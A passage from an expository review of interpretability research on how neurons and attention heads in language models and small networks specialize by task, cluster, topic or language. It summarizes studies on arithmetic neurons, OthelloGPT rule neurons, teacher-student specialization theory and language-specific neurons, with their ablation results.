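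Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, followed the process through training in a small transformer that learned to break synthetic text at one fixed width. The curve of counts emerged fairly suddenly, at the same time as accurate line breaking. Removing the same directions had no effect early in training but did more damage as the curve took shape. This is good evidence that the model came to depend on the curve, though the setting is much simpler than ordinary text.

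Models divide up some other ordered quantities in the same way, but not all. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested bracket depth, code indentation, position in a table and the order of magnitude of numbers in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Qwen3-4B. For the Gemma models, they took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that varied most with each quantity and called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its average. At the best layer, 15 of the 20 bracket features were selective in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one.

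Selective features don't always form an orderly set, however. For orders of magnitude, 12 and 10 of the 20 features were selective, but their responses were erratic, and none rose or fell steadily with the size of the number. The bracket features may mainly separate depth zero from everything else. The average hidden states for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, and a classifier trained to read the depth was right for at least 99% of its training tokens but only 53% to 57% of new ones.

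Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each head's query matrix rearranges the distances between values, on a scale where 0 means the pattern of distances stays the same. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen and 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models. The ratio of the highest head's score to the average was similar in all three models, so Qwen's heads rearrange distances more overall but are not more specialized. These scores cannot show whether several heads divide a range through different offsets, as heads do in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

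### Neurons for ranges and digit patterns in arithmetic

An arithmetic prompt contains two known numbers, so an experimenter can map a neuron's response to every pair. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this with prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four language models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B. In that model, one attention head copies the first number to the final token, another copies the operator and a third copies the second number. Neurons in the later layers then produce the answer, and about 200 per layer (1.5%) are enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

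Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical rule. For example, one is highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the model's scores for numbers in that range. Other rules concern remainders (the result is divisible by 8), digit patterns (the tens digit is 5) or equal operands, the operands being the two numbers in the prompt. To decide whether a neuron follows a given rule, Nikankin and colleagues used this procedure:

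1. Record the neuron's activation for pairs of operands from 0 to 300.
2. If the neuron is supposed to promote the answer directly, multiply each activation by the score that its outgoing weights give to the correct answer.
3. List the k prompts that satisfy the rule and the k prompts with the highest values for the neuron.
4. Assign the rule to the neuron if the two lists have more than 60% of their prompts in common.

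For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons received at least one label. A label is stronger evidence for some rules than for others. Half of all prompts have an even first operand, so a neuron whose activation didn't depend on the first operand would score about 50% on the rule "the first operand is even", close to the 60% threshold. For a rule that an operand falls in a range of 30 numbers, that score would be about 10%, so reaching 60% is a much stronger result. The candidate ranges also overlap, and one neuron can have several labels.

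The model gets a precise answer by adding up many such imprecise contributions. Suppose that one neuron raises the scores of results between 150 and 180, a second does so for even results, a third for results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and a fourth for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 meet the first three conditions, and of these only 158 meets the fourth. If each neuron adds the same amount to the scores, 158 has the highest total, although none of the neurons raises the score of 158 alone.

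Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablations. In the first, they removed all the neurons labelled with a given rule. Accuracy on prompts that satisfied the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. They attribute the partial loss to neurons that don't respond to some of the prompts they should, and to the remaining rules, which still support the right answer. In the second, they removed neurons labelled with several of the rules that applied to each prompt. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons labelled with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer this way brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

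Llama3-8B's wrong answers also fit this account. On average, more labeled neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly smaller. Judging only by the number of neurons that applied, one would have expected the model to do better on the prompts it got wrong.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether models use the same neurons when an arithmetic problem appears as symbols, Python code or a story. In three Llama models, they found a set of neurons that was important in all three formats. For problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but failed in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition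 and subtraction, while copying those of random neurons corrected almost none.

The labels varied more with the wording of the problem than the neurons did. Averaged over the four operations, only 31% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats, although the sets overlapped far more than expected by chance. For symbolic addition, the procedure assigned 808 labels for digit patterns in the result, 596 for remainders and 387 for ranges, so "range neurons" are a minority of the neurons that do arithmetic.

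### Groups of neurons with different periods

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that divide up addition by the regular intervals at which digit patterns and remainders repeat. These are about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. The model uses many of the same ones for sums, hours, weekdays and months. To work out which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February.

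The 28 neurons form separate clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The combined output of the cluster with period T points at an angle of 2π(a + b)/T in its own plane, like the hand of a clock with T hours. If the sum is 14, the hand for period 2 points to 0 (even), the hands for periods 5 and 10 point to 4, and the hand for period 20 points to 14. The planes are perpendicular to each other, so the clusters' outputs don't interfere.

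The clusters form a partition, with each cluster handling one period, but the neurons within a cluster overlap. Each neuron adds an arrow of some length and direction, and only the sum of these arrows gives the correct angle. The partition divides the information about the answer rather than the inputs, because every cluster contributes to every sum the network computes.

Ablation supports this description. Removing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the correct answer to neighboring numbers with the wrong parity. The clusters with longer periods are probably incomplete, since most of the drop from 95% to 86% came from problems with two large operands.

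*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports single neurons in a version of the same model that track the ones digit or the tens digit of a sum. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds periodic representations of numbers across different language models, but in models that learn only addition, whether these representations appear depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers.

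### Rules for patterns on an Othello board

Board games allow a similar test in two dimensions. In Othello, a player places a disc so that it and another of the player's discs are at either end of a straight line of one or more of the opponent's discs, which then change color. OthelloGPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves from sequences of random legal moves. Its training data included neither the rules nor a picture of the board, yet over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

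Some attention heads in Othello-GPT divide the game by player. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained models of this kind and found heads that attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others that attend only to the opponent's moves. In the third of eight layers, half of the heads were of each type, with almost no exceptions. The heads in that layer come close to partitioning the move sequence, although several heads cover each player's moves and the researchers did not remove any of them.

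Later layers contain neurons that respond to particular arrangements of discs. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for them with decision trees, which predict a value from a series of yes-or-no questions. For each neuron, they trained a tree on 6,000 games to predict the activation from the state of every square (mine, the opponent's or empty), the latest move and the discs it flipped. They allowed at most four questions on any path through a tree. Each path that ends in a high activation gives a rule, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is the opponent's and E2 is mine". These conditions make C0 a legal move along a diagonal. A neuron can have several such paths, so its full description is a list of alternative rules.

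In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). The model's accuracy stayed high when neurons that passed this threshold were replaced with their trees' predictions, but fell sharply when they were set to zero or to their average values, so the trees capture most of what these neurons contribute. The other neurons may follow rules with more than four conditions, respond to continuous quantities or work only in groups.

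Singh and colleagues also tested whether the neurons for one pattern matter only for that pattern. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They removed the neurons that the trees linked to one pattern (the target). They then measured the probability of the move in positions with only the target pattern and in positions with only the other pattern (the control).

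| Result of removing the target's neurons | All 60 squares, target | All 60 squares, control | 48 outer squares, target | 48 outer squares, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Move falls below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Move falls below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

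A perfect partition would produce large falls in the target columns and none in the control columns. The ablation did more damage to the target pattern on every measure, especially on the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block, so the neurons specialize by pattern. But even on those outer squares, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the target positions. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model has other ways of predicting these moves, which their trees don't capture. The ablation damaged the control pattern more near the center than on the outer squares, which suggests that squares near the center share more of their neurons.

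## How neurons in an ordinary network come to serve separate clusters

OthelloGPT's design does not assign board patterns to neurons, so the rules its neurons follow must come from training. Artificial data make it easier to see how training divides inputs among neurons, because the experimenter knows which group each input belongs to. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer on such data, without providing the group of each input.

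### Twenty-five clusters with different rules

Each input is a list of 60 numbers and belongs to one of 25 equally common clusters:

- Numbers 1 to 25 identify the cluster. For an input from cluster c, number c is close to 1 and the other 24 are close to 0, with random noise of standard deviation 0.125.
- Numbers 26 to 50 vary at random around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Only number 25 + c matters for cluster c.
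- Numbers 51 to 60 are irrelevant.

For an input from cluster c, the network has to predict a value that depends only on number 25 + c (number 32 for cluster 7, for instance). The relationship is a quadratic, cubic, sine or S-shaped curve, depending on the cluster. A network that ignored the first 25 numbers could not determine which of the next 25 to use. Each cluster therefore has two directions of its own, one for its mean (number c) and one for prediction (number 25 + c).

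The networks had 4,096 hidden neurons and learned from 500,000 examples. To decide whether a neuron's weights serve one cluster, Abedsoltan and colleagues computed a specialization score for each neuron and cluster:

S = √(w_c² + w₂₅₊c²) / |w|

Here w_c and w₂₅₊c are the neuron's weights on the cluster's two numbers, and |w| is the length of its whole weight vector. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.6 and 0.7 on numbers 7 and 32, and its other weights have a combined length of 0.3. Its score for cluster 7 is then 0.95. The researchers called a neuron specialized if its highest score was at least 0.9.

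The monosemanticity score measures a neuron's activity instead of its weights. It is the neuron's activation energy on its own cluster divided by the sum of its activation energies on all 25 clusters. A neuron that responded equally to every cluster would score 4%.

The study compared ReLU, GELU, SwiGLU and ReGLU neurons, the last of which replace SwiGLU's smooth function with a ReLU. SwiGLU and ReGLU neurons are gated, meaning that each has two weighted sums, and the one that passes through the function is called the gate. The weights of both sums had to align with the same cluster. The table covers only active neurons, the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the total importance. For ReLU and GELU neurons, importance is the size of the outgoing weight times the length of the incoming weight vector, and the gated types use a similar product. The last column is the product of the two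 before it.

| Neuron type | Active neurons | Specialized (share of active) | More than half of energy from own cluster (share of specialized) | Both (share of active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 65.7% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 45.7% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 95.6% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 71.8% | 41% |

The alignment is not a coincidence, because none of the same neurons reached a score of 0.9 when Abedsoltan and colleagues gave them random weight directions. But the last column is the best measure of a division of labor, and it stays below half for every type. The ReLU network has the most neurons counted in that column, about 400, or an average of 16 per cluster, compared with 100 to 170 neurons in the others. It also has the lowest share, since they make up only one in ten of its active neurons.

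### Why aligned weights don't guarantee selective activity

Two made-up neurons for cluster 7 show how the two scores can come apart:

- relu(x₇ + x₃₂)
- relu(3x₇ + x₃₂ − 3)

The neurons relu(x₇ + x₃₂) and relu(3x₇ + x₃₂ − 3) both have a perfect specialization score, because they have no weight on any number other than x₇ and x₃₂. On inputs from other clusters, x₇ is close to 0 but x₃₂ still varies, so the first neuron is active about half the time and draws only 14% of its activation energy from cluster 7. In the second neuron, 3x₇ cancels the bias of −3 on inputs from cluster 7. On other inputs, x₃₂ has to exceed about 3 to activate the neuron, which rarely happens, so it draws about 98% of its activation energy from cluster 7.

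A gated neuron can use separate factors to detect the cluster and to carry the information for the prediction. In relu(x₇ − 0.5) × x₃₂, the gate relu(x₇ − 0.5) does the first and x₃₂ does the second. This may be why nearly all the specialized ReGLU neurons were mostly active on their own cluster. The share was lower for SwiGLU neurons, perhaps because their gates seldom close completely.

The shares also depend on the data. Abedsoltan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 clusters and only 40 numbers per input, so the clusters' directions had to overlap. Each cluster had one predictive direction in one version and three in another. The table gives the share of active neurons that passed both tests.

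| Neuron type | 25 clusters, separate directions | 50 clusters, one predictive direction each | 50 clusters, three predictive directions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10% | 22% | 24% |
| GELU | 36% | 49% | 56% |
| ReGLU | 42% | 75% | 95% |
| SwiGLU | 41% | 27% | 36% |

A network whose neurons divide up the clusters more cleanly isn't necessarily more accurate. SwiGLU, the type used in many current language models, divides the clusters much less cleanly than ReGLU when the directions overlap, but it made the most accurate predictions. In the experiment with 25 clusters, its mean squared error on new inputs was 0.005, compared with 0.012 for ReGLU, 0.023 for GELU and 0.054 for ReLU. With 50 clusters and one predictive direction each, its error was 0.004, compared with 0.011 for ReGLU.

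The neurons' combined activity can identify an input's cluster even when most individual neurons do not. In a separate experiment with 2 to 50 clusters, the researchers trained ReLU networks and recorded how much each active neuron contributed on each input. They then grouped inputs with similar patterns of contributions, using the number of clusters but not the true assignments. Separate predictors fitted to these groups were nearly as accurate as predictors fitted to the true clusters.

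All this evidence comes from weights and activations. Abedsoltan and colleagues removed the inactive neurons and refitted the remaining outgoing weights, and accuracy stayed close to that of the full network. But they did not test whether removing the neurons for one cluster would leave predictions for the other 24 intact.

### How a random start picks a neuron's cluster

Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that neurons come to align with single clusters early in training, in a simplified version of the problem. The network has ReLU neurons without biases and, in effect, unlimited data. The clusters overlap, and all of them use the same cubic curve. The incoming weights start out very small and the outgoing weights start at zero. Training then proceeds as follows:

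1. The network's output is close to zero, so its error is almost the same as the target. Each neuron changes nearly as if it were the only one.
2. A neuron's outgoing weight becomes positive or negative, depending on whether the neuron's response correlates positively or negatively with the target.
3. The neuron's incoming weights turn in whichever direction strengthens that correlation.

For K clusters, the correlation is

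−(1 / K√6) Σ b_c φ(b_c) ρ_c³

where the sum runs over the clusters, b_c and ρ_c are the neuron's weights along the cluster's mean and predictive directions, and φ is the standard bell curve. The formula applies to a weight vector of length 1, so the squares of all the b's and ρ's add up to 1. Because of the cube, concentrating on one cluster pays off. A neuron that splits its weights evenly between two clusters achieves only about half the correlation of one that puts them all on a single cluster. Mixtures can balance, but only as a ball balances on a ridge, and the slightest tilt towards one cluster grows. Almost every random start therefore leads to a single cluster, where the neuron has a weight of about 0.46 along the mean and 0.89 along the predictive direction, apart from their signs.

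A neuron's starting direction alone determines which cluster it ends up with, and each cluster is equally likely. A network therefore needs more neurons than clusters to be likely to cover them all. According to the proof, K ln(K/η) neurons are enough to cover all K clusters with probability at least 1 − η. For 25 clusters and a 1% risk of missing any, that is 196 neurons.

The proof is about weights, and the neurons it describes would not be selective in their activity. With 25 clusters, a neuron at the one-cluster solution would get about 8% or 2% of its activation energy from its own cluster, depending on the signs of its weights, compared with 4% if it were equally active on all clusters. The selectivity of neurons in the experiments must come from something outside the proof, such as biases or the later stages of training.

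### What the division saves in training data

A network can learn from fewer examples when it uses each predictive direction only for the cluster it belongs to. Abedsoltan and colleagues compared their networks with the Recursive Feature Machine, a method that learns which directions in the data matter but applies the same set of directions to every input. With one or two clusters, the two were about equally accurate. With 10 and then 50 clusters, the Recursive Feature Machine lost most of its lead over a simpler method that learns no directions, and the networks outperformed both. With 50 predictive directions in a 20-dimensional space, every direction matters to some cluster, so a method that uses one set for all inputs can ignore almost none of them.

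A second theorem is about how the amount of data needed grows with the number of clusters, K. A suitably sized network can approach perfect accuracy if the number of examples grows in proportion to K⁷. No fixed power of K is enough for the Recursive Feature Machine, even if it starts with the correct set of directions. For 25 clusters, K⁷ is about six billion, far more than the 500,000 examples in the experiment, so the theorem is a poor guide to how many examples a network needs in practice. It also assumes that the first K numbers identify the cluster without noise, and that training finds the best-fitting network within a limit on the size of the weights, which gradient descent may not do. Under different assumptions, *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves that networks with a router have a similar advantage over ordinary ones.

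It is uncertain how far these results carry over to language models, because the networks have one hidden layer and the clusters in the experiments are much easier to tell apart than topics in text. In the main experiment, the centers of any two clusters are about eleven standard deviations of noise apart.

### Hidden units that all do the same job

Separate clusters give neurons' weights different directions to grow in. Researchers had earlier studied whether hidden units come to differ even when the inputs form no clusters. They used two networks of the same design, each with K hidden units. The teacher network has fixed weights and supplies the correct answers for random inputs, and the student network learns from these answers. A student unit has specialized if its weights align with one teacher unit more than with the others. The student units then differ in their weights but don't divide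 up the inputs, since all the teacher units contribute across the whole range of inputs.

With few examples, every student unit aligns equally with every teacher unit, so they all do essentially the same job. To explain why, Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, treat training as a noisy process that settles where the following quantity is smallest:

αKε − s

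Here ε is the student's error and s is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that produce the same degree of alignment. The factor α is the number of examples per weight, scaled down when training is noisier. When α is small, s dominates, and the student stays in the unspecialized state because many more weight settings produce it. When α is large, the error dominates, and the units have to differ to reduce it.

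Units with an S-shaped response specialize gradually if there are two of them, starting at an α of about 23.7, and abruptly if there are three or more. In a network with five units, a specialized solution first appears at about 44.3 and is favored from 46.6, but training can still get stuck in the unspecialized state until about 62.8. This range is wider in larger networks. With 100 units, specialization is favored from about 69, but training can get stuck until about 1,257. A network could therefore have ample data for its units to specialize and still be left with units that duplicate one another.

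ReLU networks are less prone to this. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, found a gradual change at every width, with a threshold α between about 6.1 and 6.3. The thresholds for the two kinds of unit are not comparable, because they depend on how the responses are scaled. Beyond the threshold there are two competing solutions. In the expected one, each student unit copies a teacher unit. In the other, a student unit points in the opposite direction from its teacher unit and the remaining units make up the difference. This works because relu(x) = x + relu(−x). In very large networks the two solutions are equally accurate, so we can't tell from the accuracy which one training has found, as with the two networks that compute |x|.

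These calculations assume very noisy training. Two later analyses covered lower noise levels and disagree about what happens when there is almost none. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, found a gradual change at every noise level in wide ReLU networks. If β is the inverse of the noise level, the units begin to specialize when the number of examples per weight reaches

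2π/β + (π − 2)/2

This is about 6.9 for β = 1 and falls to 0.57 as the noise disappears. In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) also found a gradual change at moderate noise, but an abrupt one when training comes close to simply minimizing the error. Just before the abrupt change, their student networks are in a "memorization" state, where students fitted to the same data resemble one another but not the teacher. Afanah and Rosenow do not report this state. They also fix the length of each unit's weight vector, whereas Pérez Ortiz and colleagues let it vary under weight decay. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

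Ordinary gradient descent took more data than the theory requires. In tests with 10 hidden units and 500 inputs, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found that it needed about 2.3 examples per weight to reach the specialized solution with ReLU units and 2.5 with S-shaped ones. The best possible method would need only one example per weight to learn the teacher perfectly.

So far the teacher's units have all mattered equally. When they do not, a network may learn only some of them. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, show that the more strongly a teacher unit contributes to the answers, the fewer examples the student needs to learn it. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) finds a sharp threshold in the amount of data, below which no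 method can recover a given unit. Below that threshold, a student can still make useful predictions. According to *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), it relies on combinations of the teacher's units without separating them. An auditor might therefore find a unit for a common pattern but none for a rare or weak one that the network still handles to some extent.

Abedsoltan and colleagues measured accuracy with 20,000 to 500,000 training examples but reported the specialization scores only for 500,000, so it is unclear whether the neurons that serve separate clusters appear at a similar threshold.

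### Starting weights that prevent specialization

Even with enough data, training may not find the specialized solution. In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025), a sampling method for ReLU networks found it only when the starting weights already contained information about the teacher. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that even random starting weights can matter, and that they matter more than the type of neuron. Sebastian Goldt and colleagues had reported in 2019 that networks with S-shaped units specialize and ReLU networks do not. By choosing the starting weights, Jarvis and colleagues produced the opposite result, in which a ReLU student specialized and an S-shaped one didn't.

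They explain this as a race between units. In their simplest case, two hidden units without a nonlinear function learn a task that either could do alone. If a unit has incoming weights w and outgoing weight h, its imbalance is λ = h² − |w|², and this value stays constant throughout training. For standardized inputs, the speed at which the unit learns depends on

k = √(4s² + λ²)

where s is the strength of the relationship between inputs and answers. If s is 1, for example, k is 2 for a balanced unit and about 3.6 for one with an imbalance of 3. As the faster unit learns, it leaves less error for the other to correct, so the slower unit slows down further. If the faster unit finishes before the other has properly started, it does the whole job and the other stays idle. If the two have equal imbalances, they share the work.

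Jarvis and colleagues then trained a nonlinear student with two hidden units to learn from a teacher with one. They set the student's outgoing weights to r cos θ and r sin θ, so that only one unit is connected to the output at θ = 0 and both have equal weights at θ = 45°. For both ReLU and S-shaped units, θ had the strongest effect on whether one unit took over, but the overall size of the weights also mattered. Specialization here means that one unit does the task and the other doesn't, so the experiment addresses a narrower question than whether many units divide up many clusters.

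Specialization can affect how well a network learns a second task without forgetting the first, even if it makes no difference to accuracy on the first. The researchers trained students on a second task and tried to prevent forgetting with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights most important for the first task. If one of a student's two units had taken over the first task, the penalty could protect that unit while the other learned the second task, and the student did well on both. If the units had shared the first task, both were equally important to it, so a strong penalty blocked new learning and a weak one allowed forgetting.

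The starting weights also mattered in a deeper network that learned to compress and reconstruct pictures of simple 3D shapes. When Jarvis and colleagues made the starting weights smaller in the encoder's early layers and larger in its output layer, the network's internal variables corresponded more closely to separate properties of the pictures, and the reconstructions were about as good. The researchers regard this as preliminary support for their theory, because the theory covers only much simpler networks.

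In the networks that Abedsoltan and colleagues trained on clusters, many neurons specialized without such an imbalance. Each ReLU or GELU neuron started with an outgoing weight equal in size to the length of its incoming weight vector. The neurons probably still specialized because those drawn to different clusters reduce different parts of the error, so when one neuron reduces its part, the others still have error to reduce. However, all these networks started from very small weights, as the proof also requires, and Abedsoltan and colleagues did not test whether larger starting weights would produce fewer specialized neurons.

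## Heads and neurons in dense models that favor one language, class or type of data

Real text and photographs rarely fall into clusters as distinct as the artificial ones that Abedsoltan and colleagues used. Code differs from prose in subject, vocabulary, punctuation and amount of repetition, and a component could respond to any of these.

### How much a head has learned about one kind of data

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward neurons on a varied collection of text. They then estimated how much each head had learned, using the idea that the more a head has learned, the fewer nearby settings of its weights work as well as the trained ones.

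Let V(t) be the volume of nearby weight settings that raise the model's loss (its prediction error) by less than t. The local learning coefficient is

λ = −log₂[V(t/2) / V(t)]

in the limit as t shrinks to zero. Suppose a head had a single weight and the loss rose with the square of any change to it. The range of acceptable values would then be proportional to √t, so halving t would multiply the range by about 0.71, and λ would be 1/2. If the loss rose with the fourth power, λ would be 1/4, and a weight with no effect on the loss would add nothing.

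The "refined" version varies only one head's weights and can measure the loss on one kind of data, such as code. Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a real head, so Wang and colleagues estimated λ from the average rise in loss as they randomly moved the weights around near their trained values. The estimate assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which is uncertain, so they trust the ranking of the heads more than the values of λ.

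The 16 heads had similar coefficients early in training and then diverged. When the researchers grouped the heads by how their coefficients changed during training, the groups matched what the heads did at the end. Eleven had mainly memorized common token sequences, two attended to the previous token and one attended to the current token. The remaining two were induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

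The two induction heads had higher coefficients for code than the other heads in their layer, probably because code repeats variable names and syntax so often. Their coefficients were nearly equal on the full training data, but one head's was clearly higher on code. The researchers then ablated each head and looked at which predictions suffered most. For the head with the higher code coefficient, these predictions more often involved punctuation and special characters. That head also formed several thousand training steps after the other. It is more specialized for code, but both heads complete repeated sequences wherever they occur, so they don't divide the text into code for one and prose for the other.

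A follow-up suggests that the heads differ mainly in the token patterns they respond to. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how heads in the same kind of model would respond if the training data shifted slightly towards, for example, code or legal text, and broke each response down by token. A single response pattern explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, so the heads' responses largely vary together. The leading patterns followed word parts, spacing and repeated sequences, which code and prose contain in different proportions.

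### Image labels divided among four heads

Labeled photographs allow a more direct count. Koresh, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi*, studied a small image transformer with seven blocks of four heads each. They had trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They assigned class labels to heads as follows:

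1. Freeze the network up to the heads of one block, and train a new classifier on the heads' 256 outputs (64 per head).
2. Disconnect all but one of these outputs, show the network images of every class, and record the average score that each class of image gives to each label.
3. Keep the scores above 30% of the highest, and find the small groups of labels that images from the same group score highly.
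4. Count how often each label appears in such groups across a head's 64 outputs. Assign the label to that head if the count is at least twice any other head's.

| Block | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Labels without a head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 4 | 26 | 5 | 4 | 61 |
| Seventh | 23 | 15 | 15 | 21 | 26 |

Koresh and colleagues also give 23 as the number for the leading head in the sixth block, but only 26 is consistent with their total of 39. The uneven split in that block is less certain than the more even one in the seventh, where about 70 labels had a head of their own whether the required ratio was 1.5 or 2.5. Earlier blocks reached that number only with ratios below 1.4.

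The heads in the seventh block also tended to dominate related labels. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 categories of five, and one head dominated every label in two of these categories. A random choice of 25 labels would include only 0.015 complete categories on average. In a similar network trained on 102 kinds of flower, 68 of them were divided among the last four heads, with 14 to 20 each. With only ten classes, however, no head dominated any label.

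Each head was more accurate on its own labels than the other heads were, but this accuracy comes from a classifier that the researchers trained for the test. It shows that information about those labels is easiest to read from that head, though the original network may not read it there. Removing a head from the original network and measuring accuracy on that head's labels would settle this, but the study did not do so.

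### Heads that write words on one topic

Attention heads in language models can specialize in the words they promote. Each token has a direction in the model's final layer, and a head that writes along this direction raises the token's score. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) collected a head's outputs over many prompts and searched for the few token directions that best reproduced them all. The search picks the best direction, subtracts what it explains and repeats. In Mistral-7B, one head's top tokens were "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden", "Clinton" and "COVID". Other heads promoted nationalities, months or numbers.

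Basile and colleagues found the heads for a chosen topic by restricting the search to words on that topic and ranking heads by the share of variance these words explained. They then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs. Reversing eight heads chosen for country names, less than 1% of the model's heads, noticeably reduced performance on trivia questions whose answer is a country. Performance on other questions fell more slowly, and reversing random heads had no significant effect. Reversing 32 heads chosen for offensive words reduced the number of toxic responses by 34% on one set of prompts and 51% on another.

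Reversing a head is harsher than removing it, because the reversed head suppresses the words it used to promote. These results show that the heads can control a topic, but they may overstate how much the model depends on them. The heads are also divided by output rather than input. A question about a football tournament and one about a river can both have a country as the answer, and answering either would require the "country" heads.

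Tasks that call for similar words share heads. In LLaVA, a model that takes both images and text, reversing the heads chosen for recognizing digits also impaired the recognition of traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that some heads in such models attend mainly to image tokens, others mainly to text, and some to both.

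### When theory predicts one head per task

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* that heads can divide up tasks even when nothing assigns the tasks to them. Their model has one attention layer. Each prompt contains example pairs of vectors x and y, followed by a new x whose y the model must predict. The relationship between x and y changes from prompt to prompt but always consists of several independent tasks, each linking one part of x to one part of y.

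Training goes through three phases. At first the error falls slowly while each head begins to favor one task slightly. Then each head quickly settles on a single task and the error drops sharply. Finally the weights converge, with one head producing nearly all the output for each task. The starting weights determine which head takes which task, much as they determine a neuron's cluster in the proof by Abedsoltan and colleagues. When there are as many heads as tasks, the best possible single-head model's error is larger than the multi-head model's by a factor equal to the number of heads.

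The proof requires enough heads for all the tasks and starting weights that already line up with the structure of the tasks. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) finds that for some numbers of heads and tasks, the heads instead handle the tasks in superposition. In a different model, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, find that heads don't specialize at first, then align one after another with separate signals in the data. They designed the model to capture the common observation that many heads in real transformers remain redundant. The heads in Chen and colleagues' model also don't divide the inputs, since every prompt contains every task.

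### Selecting neurons for a language

Language is a more natural test of division by input, because most passages are in only one language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the selection method that most later studies use or criticize. For each neuron, they measured the share of each language's tokens on which it was active, then divided these shares by their sum to get proportions q. The neuron's score is the entropy −Σ q ln q, which is low if most of the activity comes from one or two languages.

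Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Chinese tokens and 3% of tokens in each of six other languages. Its entropy is about 0.95, compared with 1.95 for a neuron that is equally active in all seven. A neuron that was active 100 times less often in every language would have the same entropy as the first, so Tang and colleagues added a minimum activity level. They kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

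Selecting neurons by entropy picked out about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons in the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters. Each of the six other languages had between about 5,000 and 6,200, but English had only 836. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model needs fewer specialized neurons for its dominant language. Selecting by entropy would also miss any neuron that the model uses for both English and other languages.

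Silencing a language's neurons in a smaller Llama 2 mainly raised the perplexity of text in that language. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and higher is worse.) The effect was less selective when the largest model had to answer questions. GPT-4 graded its answers from 1 to 10, and the intact model's average grades ranged from 2.86 in Japanese to 4.30 in Chinese. The table shows how many points each language lost (a minus sign marks a gain):

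| Neurons silenced | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.61 | 1.69 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
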